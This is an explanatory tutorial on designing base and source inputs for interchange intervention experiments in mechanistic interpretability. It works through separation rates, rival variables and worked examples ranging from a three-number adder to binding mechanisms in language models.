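# Choosing base and source inputs that expose accidental matches in interchange intervention tests

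## What the test measures and how a wrong variable can pass it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A network turns an input into an output through its activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce at each layer. Researchers can read and overwrite every activation, but a full list of them explains very little to a person. They therefore look for a short algorithm with a few named quantities, such as the carry bit in an addition, and for evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

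The interchange intervention is the standard experiment for getting that evidence. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) were early to use it on the language model BERT, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. The experiment rests on a theory called causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose the theory as a foundation for the whole field, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks.

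Reading activations is easier than copying them, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information they contain. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a small network in which a probe, a classifier trained to read a quantity off the activations, finds information that plays no part in producing the output. Copying activations changes what the later layers receive, so it can show whether the network uses the information. The method's weakness is that its results depend on the choice of inputs. Two quantities can predict the same output on every pair of inputs tested, in which case the wrong one passes with the same score as the right one.

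### One swap, step by step

The proposed algorithm is called the high-level algorithm, and the quantities it computes between input and output are its high-level variables. A site is a part of the network's activations: some neurons, a whole vector, or a subspace of one. An alignment is the claimed match between variables and sites. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also includes in the alignment a map from the activations at a site to the values of the variable. The experimenter can pick the site by hand or learn it with an optimiser.

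A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab walks through a swap on a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers into an intermediate sum S, keeps the third apart, and then adds the two results. The alignment places S at a particular group of hidden activations. The experimenter picks a base input, (1, 3, 5), on which the network will run with part of its activations replaced, and a source input, (4, 5, 6), which supplies the replacement. (Many papers call the source the counterfactual input.)

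The experimenter first makes the swap in the algorithm by hand. On the base input, S is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input, S is 9 and the output is 15. Putting the source's value of S into the base computation gives 9 + 5, so the hypothesis predicts 14.

The experimenter then runs the network on the source and records the activations at the site. Next, the experimenter runs the network on the base, replaces the activations at the site with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the network outputs 14, the Stanford AI Lab counts this as "a piece of evidence" that the site holds S. An output of 9 would mean that the swap had no effect on this pair. An output of 15 would suggest that the site holds the sum of all three numbers.

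If the source is instead (4, 5, 5), the hypothesis that the site holds S still predicts 14. But the hypothesis that the site holds the whole sum also predicts 14, because the base and source have the same third number. An output of 14 therefore no longer distinguishes the two hypotheses, even though the network hasn't changed.

### The score, and the set of pairs behind it

A single base–source pair proves little, so experimenters test many. The set of pairs they use is called the intervention set, D. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs in D for which the network's output after the swap matches the output the hypothesis predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that averages over every ordered pair of inputs, and adds that researchers often use a random sample instead because there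 are so many pairs. The pairs are ordered because using b as the base and s as the source is a different experiment from the reverse.

In the later and more general definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the average runs over a probability distribution of interventions that someone has to choose. IIA therefore depends on the network, the hypothesis with its alignment, and D. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also point out that in the degenerate case where base and source are always the same input, the swap replaces activations with themselves, and IIA reduces to the network's ordinary accuracy on the task. Every hypothesis whose algorithm solves the task then gets the same score, whichever variable it names.

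Less extreme sets have a milder form of the same defect because the metric depends only on the output that the high-level algorithm produces under the intervention, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. A pair therefore cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same output for it.

Let U and V be two candidate variables for one site. For a given pair, pred(U) is the output that the U hypothesis predicts, pred(V) is the output that the V hypothesis predicts, and net is the network's output after the swap. A pair is a separating pair if pred(U) and pred(V) differ. The separation rate of U and V on D, written sep(U, V), is the share of separating pairs in D.

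On a pair that doesn't separate them, U and V either both match the network or both miss. Any gap between their scores has to come from the separating pairs, so for any network whatsoever

|IIA(U) − IIA(V)| ≤ sep(U, V).

Suppose now that the site really holds V. Then net equals pred(V) on every pair. The U hypothesis matches the network exactly where pred(U) equals pred(V), which is everywhere except on the separating pairs. Hence

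IIA(U) = 1 − sep(U, V).

So a wrong hypothesis's score depends on the share of pairs in D that could expose it. With no separating pairs, it scores 100%. With 5% separating pairs, it scores 95%, which many readers would take for a good result with a little noise.

The identity rests on two assumptions. One is that the network implements V exactly and computes the output from it without error. Experimenters can get closer to this by discarding inputs that the network gets wrong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep only inputs that their model classifies correctly before any swap, so that a failure after the swap counts against the alignment hypothesis rather than reflecting the model's inability to do the task.

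The other assumption is that the swap moves the value of V from source to base and nothing else that matters. The 2023 paper on finding alignments contains a tiny network that violates this assumption. The network computes "p and q" from two hidden neurons and outputs true when their sum exceeds 1.8. The first neuron takes the value 0.94p − 0.34q and the second 0.34p + 0.94q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network gives the correct output for all four inputs. Suppose the first neuron holds p, and take the base (false, true) and the source (true, true). After the swap, the algorithm has p and q both true, so it predicts true. In the network, the first neuron takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second keeps 0.94 from the base. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs false.

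This failure occurs because the first neuron encodes a little of q as well as p. It is the only failure among the 16 ordered pairs with these weights, so the hypothesis scores 15 out of 16. The problem is the choice of site, since rotating the coordinates of the two neurons by 20 degrees gives sites at which every swap comes out as predicted.

The identity still holds approximately when the network occasionally departs from pred(V). If it departs on a share e of the pairs, the score of U differs from 1 − sep(U, V) by at most e. But even small departures make a score hard to interpret on its own. An IIA of 95% could come from the right variable in a slightly noisy network, or from the wrong variable in a perfect network tested on a set with few separating pairs. An experimenter needs the separation rate to know whether the second explanation is possible.

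### A wrong hypothesis that scores 81.25%

Take a network that computes

Y = (A and B) or C,

where A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time. The formula comes from the 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on it and measured an IIA of about 0.78 for a wrong hypothesis of the kind described here. The percentages below are idealised arithmetic on the formula, for a network without noise or side effects, and are not their measurements.

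Suppose the site holds C and the experimenter believes it holds Y, the finished output. This hypothesis predicts that swapping in the source's activations will make the network output Y as computed on the source. But the swap transfers only C. The network combines it with "A and B" from the base and outputs (A and B)(base) or C(source).

If C is true in the source, both expressions are true, whatever the rest. If C is false in the source, the prediction reduces to "A and B" in the source and the network's output to "A and B" in the base. So the two differ only when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between base and source. There are 8 possible inputs and 64 ordered pairs:

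| Source | Base | Pairs | Hypothesis predicts | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C true | any | 32 | true | true |
| C false, "A and B" false | "A and B" false | 18 | false | false |
| C false, "A and B" true | "A and B" true | 2 | true | true |
| C false, "A and B" true | "A and B" false | 6 | true | false |
| C false, "A and B" false | "A and B" true | 6 | false | true |

Twelve of the 64 pairs separate the two variables, a separation rate of 18.75%. The wrong hypothesis cannot fail on the other 52 pairs, so it scores 81.25% even when the test uses all 64.

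Which input is the base and which is the source also matters. With values listed in the order A, B, C, the base (false, false, true) and the source (true, true, false) form a separating pair, because the hypothesis predicts true and the network outputs false. If the two inputs are swapped, C is true in the source and the prediction and the output are both true, so the inputs no longer form a separating pair.

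The same hypothesis gets very different scores on different input sets. Removing the two inputs on which "A and B" is true leaves six inputs, which form 36 ordered pairs. On every pair, the prediction and the output both equal the source's value of C, so IIA is 100% even though the site holds C and not the hypothesized Y.

If the test instead uses only the 24 pairs in which "A and B" differs between base and source, IIA is 50%. In half of these pairs C is true in the source, which forces both sides to be true, and in the other half the hypothesis fails. Also requiring C to be false in the source leaves only the 12 separating pairs, on which IIA is zero.

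Random draws can't bring the wrong hypothesis's score near zero in this example. Suppose base and source are drawn independently from one pool, in which "A and B" is true in a share q of the inputs and C is still independent and true half the time. The separation rate is then 2q(1 − q) × ½, or q(1 − q). If A and B are fair and independent, q is ¼ and the rate is the 18.75% from before. The rate peaks at 25% when q = ½, so the wrong hypothesis scores at least 75% under every such pool.

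### Accidental matches

The 100% score on the six inputs is an accidental match, meaning that two different variables agree only because the tested pairs never make them differ. "A and B" is false on all six inputs, so Y and C always have the same value and no swap among these inputs can distinguish them. If the base is either of the two missing inputs and the source has A, B and C all false, the hypothesis predicts false but the network outputs true.

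Y and C get identical scores on the six inputs only because of which inputs the experimenter left out. Other relations hold under every admissible change of input, meaning every change within the range of inputs that the claim covers. For example, suppose the rival hypothesis is that the site holds "not C", in an algorithm that reads the bit the other way round. Its predictions equal those of the C hypothesis on all 64 pairs, so no extra input could separate the two. The experimenter loses nothing by this, since a bit and its negation carry the same information.

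*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an account on which a physical system implements an algorithm only if the two agree in hypothetical cases as well as actual ones, so the same things would have to happen in both under each corresponding intervention. Accordingly, in the three-number adder, Geiger, Lu and colleagues draw the conclusion about a variable and its site only if the prediction equals the output for all pairs of inputs. A finite set of pairs is only a sample of these, and the sample from the six inputs leaves out every pair for which the claim fails.

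The range of inputs also limits what an exhaustive test can cover, because a swap can only install activations that some input produces. *Constructive abstraction* is stricter and requires the correspondence to hold for all the values that the alignment covers. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) presents the swap-based version as a weaker notion because in practice one may be able to check only the states that the network itself produces. So a claim about a site needs a stated range. "On inputs where 'A and B' is false, this site holds Y" is true but not very interesting for the example network, because Y equals C on those inputs, and the claim is false without the qualification.

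In their early study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts reported that BERT mimicked their algorithm on particular subsets of a dataset of sentence pairs, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, but did not claim this for the whole dataset. They also noted that many of the swaps within each subset affected the model's final prediction. Without these effects, the agreement would have meant much less, because any hypothesis that predicts no change will match on a subset where no swap changes the output.

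The way Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues map activations to values also shows what goes wrong on the six inputs. In their map, the activations that an input produces at the site stand for the value that the variable takes on that input. They warn that this can fail, because two inputs may produce the same activations at the site while the algorithm assigns the variable different values. If that happens, the hypothesis is wrong. In the idealised network, the inputs (true, true, false) and (false, false, false) both leave "C is false" at the site, although Y is true on the first and false on the second. Using both inputs exposes the conflict, but an experimenter who never uses an input with "A and B" true will miss it.

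More pairs of the same sort don't help, and neither do better error bars. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a method for putting rigorous confidence intervals around scores of this family, which hold for a declared distribution of interventions. One of its experiments varied the probability of a swap and the measure of disagreement. Up to a swap probability of 0.2, three measures gave overlapping intervals, with estimates between 0.94 and 0.99, but at 0.5 the intervals no longer overlapped. An interval of this kind accounts for sampling error within the declared distribution. Ten thousand pairs from the six inputs would give a very narrow interval around 100%, even though the hypothesis fails on 12 of the 64 pairs in the full set.

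## Listing rival variables and finding the pairs that separate them

The separation rate depends only on what two hypotheses predict, so an experimenter can calculate it without running the network. This makes it possible to check an intervention set before spending any computing time on it. The calculation needs something to compare the hypothesis with, though, so the work starts with a list of rivals, meaning other variables that the same site might hold. The procedure has four steps:

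1. List the rivals, and write each one as a complete algorithm that gives an output for any base and source.
2. Compute the output that every rival predicts for every candidate pair.
3. For every two rivals, compute the share of pairs on which their predictions differ, and enter these separation rates in a table.
4. Where a rate is too low, add pairs that separate those two rivals, and compute the table again.

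The separation rate needed to tell the right variable from a wrong one depends on how noisy the network is. If the network departs from the right variable's prediction on a share e of the pairs, the right variable scores 1 − e and a wrong one scores at most 1 − sep + e, where sep is the separation rate. The right variable is therefore certain to score higher if sep is more than 2e, which is 10% when the noise is 5%. This guarantee covers only the rivals on the list.

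If the rivals exist as code, a short loop can carry out the second and third steps. The first tutorial notebook for Goodfire's *causalab*, a code library for these experiments, shows how to define causal models (algorithms with named variables) and datasets of base–source pairs for a multiple-choice task. An experimenter who writes several such models for one task can run them all on the same pairs and compare their outputs.

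### Rivals that most tasks share

Much of the list of rival variables is the same from task to task. The three-number adder is again the example, with the hypothesis that a site holds S, the sum of the first two numbers. The base is still (1, 3, 5), but the source is now (6, 7, 2), which gives an S of 13 and an output of 15.

| What the site might hold | Kind of rival | Predicted output after the swap |
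|---|---|---|
| S | the hypothesis | 13 + 5 = 18 |
| The sum of all three numbers | final output, and child of S | 15 |
| The first number | input feature, and parent of S | 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 |
| The second number | input feature, and parent of S | 1 + 7 + 5 = 13 |
| The third number | input feature | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 |
| The tens digit of S | coarser version | 14 + 5 = 19 |
| The first two numbers, kept separately | finer version | 6 + 7 + 5 = 18 |
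| Nothing that the network uses | no effect | 9 |

A variable's parents are the quantities the algorithm computes it from, and its children are the quantities the algorithm computes from it. Both are plausible rivals because a network computes in stages, and an experimenter can easily pick a layer one stage too early or too late. In the last layers, the finished output is always a possible rival.

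The coarser version shows why a rival has to be a complete algorithm. "The site holds the tens digit of S" predicts nothing until the experimenter specifies where the units digit comes from. In the table, the units digit stays elsewhere in the network, so the swap combines the source's tens digit, 1, with the base's units digit, 4, and S becomes 14.

On this pair, every rival except the finer version predicts a different output from S. The finer version predicts the same output as S on every pair, because the network uses the first two numbers only through their sum. A zero in the separation table can therefore reflect either an accidental match or two rivals that no input separates, like C and "not C" earlier. Computing the rate over all admissible inputs, or over a large and varied sample if there are too many, usually shows which.

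In the adder, random pairs separate S from its rivals well. If all the numbers are independent random digits from 0 to 9, the separation rate between S and the whole sum is 90%, because their predictions differ whenever base and source have different third numbers. The rate is also 90% for the first number, the second number and the tens digit, 93.3% for no effect and 94.5% for the third number. If the site holds S, none of these rivals can score more than 10% in a network without noise.

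### The same table for a true-or-false task

Random pairs are much less effective when the output has only two values, because different rivals then often predict the same value. The formula Y = (A and B) or C has 8 possible inputs, which give 64 ordered pairs. Each entry in the following table is the number of these pairs that separate two rivals.

| | Y | A | B | C | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
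| "A and B" | 24 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| Y | | 28 | 28 | 12 | 30 |
| A | | | 12 | 28 | 8 |
| B | | | | 28 | 8 |
| C | | | | | 24 |

A wrong hypothesis scored 81.25% earlier because only 12 pairs separate Y from C, and some entries in the table are even smaller. Only 8 pairs separate "A and B" from A alone. If the site holds "A and B" and the experimenter believes that it holds A, the wrong hypothesis scores 56 out of 64, or 87.5%. The hypothesis that the site holds A gets the same score at a site that the network ignores, because 8 pairs separate A from no effect.

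A single pair can tell two of these rivals apart but not three, because there are only two possible outputs. The intervention set therefore needs several kinds of pair. Four pairs are enough to tell all six rivals apart. In the table below, T stands for true and F for false, and the inputs list A, B and C in that order.

| Base | Source | "A and B" | Y | A | B | C | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
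| FFF | TTF | T | T | F | F | F | F |
| FFF | FFT | F | T | F | F | T | F |
| FTF | TFF | F | F | T | F | F | F |
| TFF | FTF | F | F | F | T | F | F |

No two rival columns are the same, so if a noiseless network implements one of the six, its four outputs identify which one. An experimenter can find pairs like these by repeatedly adding the pair that separates the most rivals not yet separated. In a language task, each row would become a template that the experimenter fills with many different words, so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence.

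### Three criteria for choosing a pair

Computing the full table is more thorough than the rules of thumb that people usually learn. CS 221M's *designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction*, a lecture given at Stanford in April 2026, teaches three criteria for a base–source pair:

- The variable has different values in the base and the source.
- Swapping the variable changes the output that the algorithm predicts.
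- Swapping some other variable doesn't predict the same output.

The first two criteria make sure that the hypothesis predicts a change in the output. If the variable has the same value in both inputs, or if the output doesn't depend on it in this base, the hypothesis predicts no change, and a site that does nothing passes. A set in which every pair meets the second criterion has a do-nothing baseline of zero. But neither criterion identifies which variable caused the change. In the adder, the base (1, 3, 5) with the earlier source (4, 5, 5) meets both criteria but doesn't separate S from the whole sum.

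The lecture applies the criteria to the hierarchical equality task. The input is four items. The algorithm computes E, whether the first two items are equal, and F, whether the last two are equal. The output is true if E and F have the same value. With the base (1, 1, 2, 3), E is true and F is false, so the output is false. The lecture arrives at the source (5, 8, 13, 21), where both are false. Replacing the base's E with the source's makes both variables false, so the E hypothesis predicts true. Replacing F instead changes nothing, so the F hypothesis predicts false. The pair meets all three criteria for E, with F as the alternative.

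CS 221M calls a set of such pairs "isolate E" because E differs between base and source while F stays the same. By comparison, it says that random pairs meet none of the criteria, and that pairs that change E but let F vary meet the first two.

However, E and the final output have a separation rate of zero on the "isolate E" set. The source's own output is also true, so the hypothesis that the site holds the final output predicts true as well. The two predictions match for every pair in the set because F is the same in base and source. Putting the source's E into the base therefore gives the network the source's values of both variables, and the result must be the source's output. A site near the end of the network that holds only the final output would score 100% for E.

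The following table gives the predictions for every kind of pair, where "changes" means the output after the swap differs from the base output.

| Differs between base and source | If the site holds E | If it holds F | If it holds the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only E | changes | no change | changes |
| Only F | no change | changes | changes |
| Both E and F | changes | changes | no change |
| Neither | no change | no change | no change |

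No single pair separates E from F, from the output and from no effect. An even mixture of pairs in which only E differs and pairs in which both E and F differ covers all three comparisons. Half of the pairs separate E from F, the other half separate E from the output, and all of them separate E from no effect. They also all meet the first two criteria. Pairs in which only F differs fail both criteria, because E predicts no change on them, but they separate E from F and from the output. A filter that keeps only output-changing pairs would remove these pairs, which are a useful check that the site doesn't respond to the wrong variable.

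According to the lecture, its criteria hold only with respect to the high-level algorithm. This matters if the list of alternatives contains only the algorithm's own intermediate variables, because the site may hold something else. Suppose it holds only the first item. Copying that item from (5, 8, 13, 21) into (1, 1, 2, 3) gives (5, 1, 2, 3), in which the first two items are unequal. The predicted output is true, as it is if the site holds E. Copying only the second item also predicts true, so this pair does not distinguish E from either item.

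Swapping the base and source solves this. With (5, 8, 13, 21) as the base and (1, 1, 2, 3) as the source, the E hypothesis predicts that the output changes from true to false. Copying only the first item gives (1, 8, 13, 21), where the first two items are still unequal, so the output stays true. Changing one item can easily break an equality but rarely creates one, so including pairs where E is true in the source and false in the base will expose a site that holds only one item.

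Another example from CS 221M does separate the proposed variable from the finished output. The base is "Alice and Bob went to the library. Bob gave a book to", and the source begins with "Bob and Alice" instead. A model should complete both with "Alice". The hypothesis is that the model stores a pointer to the first occurrence of the repeated name, which is the third word in the base and the first word in the source. When copied into the base, the source's pointer points to Alice, so the algorithm treats Alice as the giver and outputs "Bob".

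The repeated name is Bob in both inputs and the finished answer is Alice in both, so copying either would leave the output unchanged. Only the pointer hypothesis predicts that the output will change to "Bob". A pair can therefore separate the hypotheses even when the network gives the same answer to both inputs before the swap.

### Position and letter in a multiple-choice question

Tasks with more than two possible outputs let an experimenter separate several rivals with a single pair. Suppose the base is a multiple-choice question with four options lettered A to D, and the correct one is in position 4, so the answer is D. One hypothesis is that a site holds the position of the correct option, and later layers look up the letter printed there. A rival is that the site already holds the letter. There are three obvious ways to construct a source.

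| Source | Source's answer | Position predicts | Letter predicts | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters A–D, correct option in position 2 | B | B | B | D |
| Letters Q–T, correct option in position 4 | T | D | T | D |
| Letters Q–T, correct option in position 2 | R | B | R | D |

The source with the old letters changes both the position and the predicted output, but it can't separate position from letter. The letter in position 2 is B in both inputs, so the two variables make the same prediction. If all questions use the letters A to D in order, each position always has the same letter, and no number of questions can separate the two.

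Changing only the letters separates the letter and position hypotheses but creates a new match. The correct option stays in position 4, so the position hypothesis predicts D, which the network also outputs if the swap does nothing. An answer of D is therefore evidence against the letter hypothesis, but not evidence that the site holds the position. Only the source that changes both letters and position gives different predictions for the letter hypothesis, the position hypothesis, and a swap that does nothing.

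If a set has equal numbers of these sources, the separation rate is two thirds between position and letter, two thirds between position and no effect, and 100% between letter and no effect. The position hypothesis would then score one third at a site that holds the letter. If every source in the set changes both, all three rates are 100%.

An experimenter can add another rival variable without making the test longer. For example, the site might hold the content of the correct option, such as the word "owl", and later layers might search the base for that word. To test this, the base can have the options A cat, B cow, C owl and D dog, with a question whose answer is "dog". The source can have the options Q dog, R owl, S cat and T cow, with a question whose answer is "owl". After the swap, the model should answer B if the site holds position, R if it holds the letter, C if it holds content,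 and D if the swap has no effect. This source separates the predictions because it reorders the options as well as relettering them. If "owl" were second in both lists, position and content would both predict B.

None of the four rivals predicts the letter A. If the network often gives it, the list is incomplete or the site holds a mixture. Recording each output, as well as whether it matched, is useful because plain IIA counts A, R and D alike as failures of the position hypothesis.

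### Three ways to retrieve a bound word

The fullest published use of this kind of design among the examples here concerns how language models connect words that belong together. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect "pie" with "Ann", which researchers call binding. Earlier work had concluded that models do this by position: the model notes that pie is in the second group and then retrieves the name from that group. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this explanation against two rivals. The three mechanisms differ in what the model stores before it retrieves the answer:

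- The positional mechanism stores the number of the group that contains the word in the question.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, and retrieves whatever goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer word itself, and then follows it to that word in the text.

The reflexive mechanism seems roundabout because it has to identify the answer before retrieving it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain it by noting that, in these models, a word's activations can include information from earlier words but not from later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" contain nothing about tea, so a model asked "Who loves tea?" can't find Tim by searching for a name with "tea" attached. But the activations at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim".

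To separate the three, they needed source inputs that rearrange the groups in a particular way. Their base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves, so the unchanged answer is "tea". Their source is in the last row of the table below. The other rows show simpler sources for comparison, and all three ask what Ann loves.

| Groups in the source | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
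|---|---|---|---|
| Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | ale | ale | ale |
| Joe–jam, Ann–ale, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | jam | ale | ale |
| Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | jam | ale | pie |

If the source keeps the base's list and changes only the question, all three mechanisms give the same prediction. Moving Ann's group to second place in the source separates the positional mechanism from the other two, because the second group in the base contains "jam". To separate the remaining two, the source also has to change what Ann loves. It can pair Ann with pie, for example, when the base pairs Ann with ale and Pete with pie.

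All these predictions are words from the base, so a pair needs at least four groups to give the three mechanisms and no effect different answers. A shortened version in CS 221M drops Tim's group, leaving three, and asks about Ann in both inputs. The unchanged answer is then "ale", which is also the lexical prediction.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that two earlier studies used lists of only two or three groups and asked only about the last word in a group. Two others used seven groups and also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Short lists favour the positional explanation because they consist mostly of first and last groups. The new results showed that asking only about the last word also mostly hides the reflexive mechanism.

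### What the separated pairs showed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks. They replaced the whole activation vector at the last word of the prompt, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The main lists had 20 groups.

The positional mechanism controlled the output when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. For middle groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of the smallest Gemma model, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms contributed more. In three-word groups, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first word, mainly on the lexical one when it was the last, and on both when it was the middle word.

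Many outputs matched none of the three predictions, and plain IIA would have counted them only as failures. The researchers looked at which words the model gave and found that the errors clustered around the group the positional mechanism pointed to. So the model seemed to use position for middle groups, but imprecisely.

Another test used pairs that did not separate the mechanisms. In one version, the positional and reflexive mechanisms pointed to the same group, and in another the positional and lexical mechanisms did. In both versions, the model consistently gave the word that the two mechanisms agreed on. An experimenter who used only such pairs would have found strong support for the positional explanation throughout the list.

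The researchers then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. It gives group i in the base the score

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P's position in the list. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. The weights and the width come from fitting the formula to data, and a higher score means a higher predicted probability for the word in that group.

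The data covered all 8,000 combinations of the three positions in a list of 20, with 150 swaps for each. The researchers used 70% of the combinations for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. They compared predicted and actual probabilities with a similarity measure that runs from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones.

| Formula | Average similarity (smallest Gemma model, music task) |
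|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position pointing to exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, pointing to exactly one group | 0.44 |

The usual positional explanation did worse than assigning equal probability to every group. That comparison makes it look weaker than it is, because a prediction that puts all its probability on one group scores badly even if it misses by only one place. Allowing the position to be imprecise raises the similarity from 0.44 to 0.76 without any other mechanism. Adding the lexical and reflexive terms raises it to 0.95. The 0.95 is not an IIA, because it is calculated from probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, not from the outputs of individual swaps.

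Removing one mechanism at a time gives clearer evidence that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms are distinct. When the question asked for the first word in a group, removing the lexical term lowered the similarity only from 0.95 to 0.94, but removing the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69. The pattern reversed for the last word, where the similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.75 without the lexical term and only to 0.92 without the reflexive term. This difference could not have appeared on pairs where the two mechanisms always agreed.

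### A pointer to the answer, or the answer itself

This design doesn't rule out the rival from the standard list in which the site already holds the finished answer. In the source, the answer to the question about Ann is "pie", so copying a finished answer would produce "pie". The reflexive mechanism also predicts "pie", because its pointer leads to that word in the base. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their main dataset can't separate these two explanations, and they built another to do so.

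In the new pairs, the source's answer is a word that doesn't occur in the base, such as "cod". After the swap, the model should output "cod" if the site holds the finished answer, but something else if the site holds a pointer, because the word it points to isn't in the base. At the layer used in the main experiments, the smallest Gemma model did not output "cod", which supports the pointer hypothesis.

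That result could also occur if the model holds the finished answer but suppresses it because the word doesn't appear in the text. The same explanation might apply to the letter R in the multiple-choice example, which isn't one of the options in the base. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap one layer later, after the model has retrieved its answer. This time the model output the source's answer, even though the word was missing from the base. They conclude that no suppressing mechanism exists, but the result only excludes suppression in the layers after the second swap. A check inside the one layer between the two swaps could still block the word, though it would be hard to tell such a check from a failed attempt to follow a pointer.

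They found further support by leaving the answer word in the base but preventing the last position of the prompt from attending to it, so the model could not look it up. The model again failed to give the source's answer at the earlier layer but gave it at the later one. They also tested the lexical mechanism by replacing "Ann" in the source with a name that doesn't occur in the base. The model then relied on the positional mechanism instead, with the same imprecision for groups in the middle of the list.

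## Drawing base and source inputs

Hand-built pairs separate the rivals that an experimenter has thought of, but most intervention sets contain hundreds or thousands of pairs, so the experimenter also needs a rule for drawing them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the theory doesn't supply one. The rule determines how often separating pairs turn up and what score a useless site gets. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate variables in language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) design the sources separately for each task and warn that naïve sampling can "undersample or exclude crucial settings".

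### Random pairs and the do-nothing baseline

The simplest rule is to draw the base and the source independently from all admissible inputs. If there are few inputs, the experimenter can use every pair instead. Pîslar and colleagues did this with the language model GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The task has 1,000 inputs, so testing every ordered pair of different inputs takes 999,000 swaps for each hypothesis. The arithmetic task in MIB has about 75,000 inputs and therefore more than five billion ordered pairs, so the experimenter has to sample.

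Each pair of inputs is worth running in both directions, so that each input serves once as the base and once as the source. In the running example, the site holds C, but the experimenter believes that it holds Y = (A and B) or C. Nine pairs of inputs can expose this mistake, but six of them do so in only one direction.

Random pairs vary every feature, including ones nobody thought of, so they can expose a rival explanation that isn't on the list. But they also reproduce the frequencies of the pool, so if a site matters only for rare inputs, few random pairs will test it. And if the output has few possible values, many pairs will have the same output before and after a correct swap.

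The second problem requires a reference score. The do-nothing baseline is the IIA a hypothesis gets when the swap leaves the base output unchanged, as it would at a site the network ignores. It equals the share of pairs on which the hypothesis predicts no change. For the hypothesis that the site holds Y, this is the share of pairs in which base and source have the same output. Y is true on five of the eight inputs and false on three, so the baseline is 25 + 9 = 34 of the 64 pairs, or 53%. The wrong hypothesis scores 81% on these pairs, which is only 28 percentage points above the baseline.

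The baseline depends on the hypothesis as well as on the pairs:

| Hypothesis about the site | Pairs with no predicted change | Do-nothing baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| C | 40 of 64 | 63% |
| "A and B" | 52 of 64 | 81% |
| A | 56 of 64 | 88% |

An IIA of 80% would be well above the baseline for Y, but for A it would be lower than the score with no intervention. Comparing two variables' scores on the same intervention set can mislead unless the experimenter reports the baseline for each. In the three-number adder, where the output has many possible values, the baseline for S with random digits is only 6.7%.

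### Pairs that should change the output, and pairs that shouldn't

An experimenter can remove the baseline by keeping only should-change pairs, where the hypothesis predicts an output different from the base output. In the running example, this leaves 30 pairs, and the baseline falls from 53% to zero. The wrong hypothesis's score falls from 81% to 70%.

However, the filter also discards 3 of the 12 separating pairs. In all three, the source is (true, true, false), and the base has C true and "A and B" false. The Y hypothesis predicts that the output stays true, but the swap copies the source's false C into the base, and the output becomes false.

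The loss can be much larger. Suppose the site holds Y and the experimenter believes it holds C. The same 12 pairs separate the two variables, but the C hypothesis predicts a change on only 24 of the 64 pairs, which include only 3 of the 12. Filtering to those 24 pairs now raises the wrong hypothesis's score from 81% to 88%. One of the nine lost pairs has the base (true, true, false) and the source (false, false, false). C is false in both, so the hypothesis predicts that the output stays true, but the site transfers the source's Y, which makes the output false.

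An intervention set needs both should-change pairs, where the hypothesis predicts that the swap changes the output, and should-stay pairs, where it predicts no change. A site fails on should-change pairs if it carries too little of the variable to change the output, and on should-stay pairs if it carries something else that affects the output. If swapping a site never affects the output, the site scores 0% on should-change pairs and 100% on should-stay pairs. If the output has only two values, a swap that always flips it gets the reverse scores. Separate scores are more informative than one average. For example, the wrong Y hypothesis scores 70% on should-change pairs and 91% on should-stay pairs.

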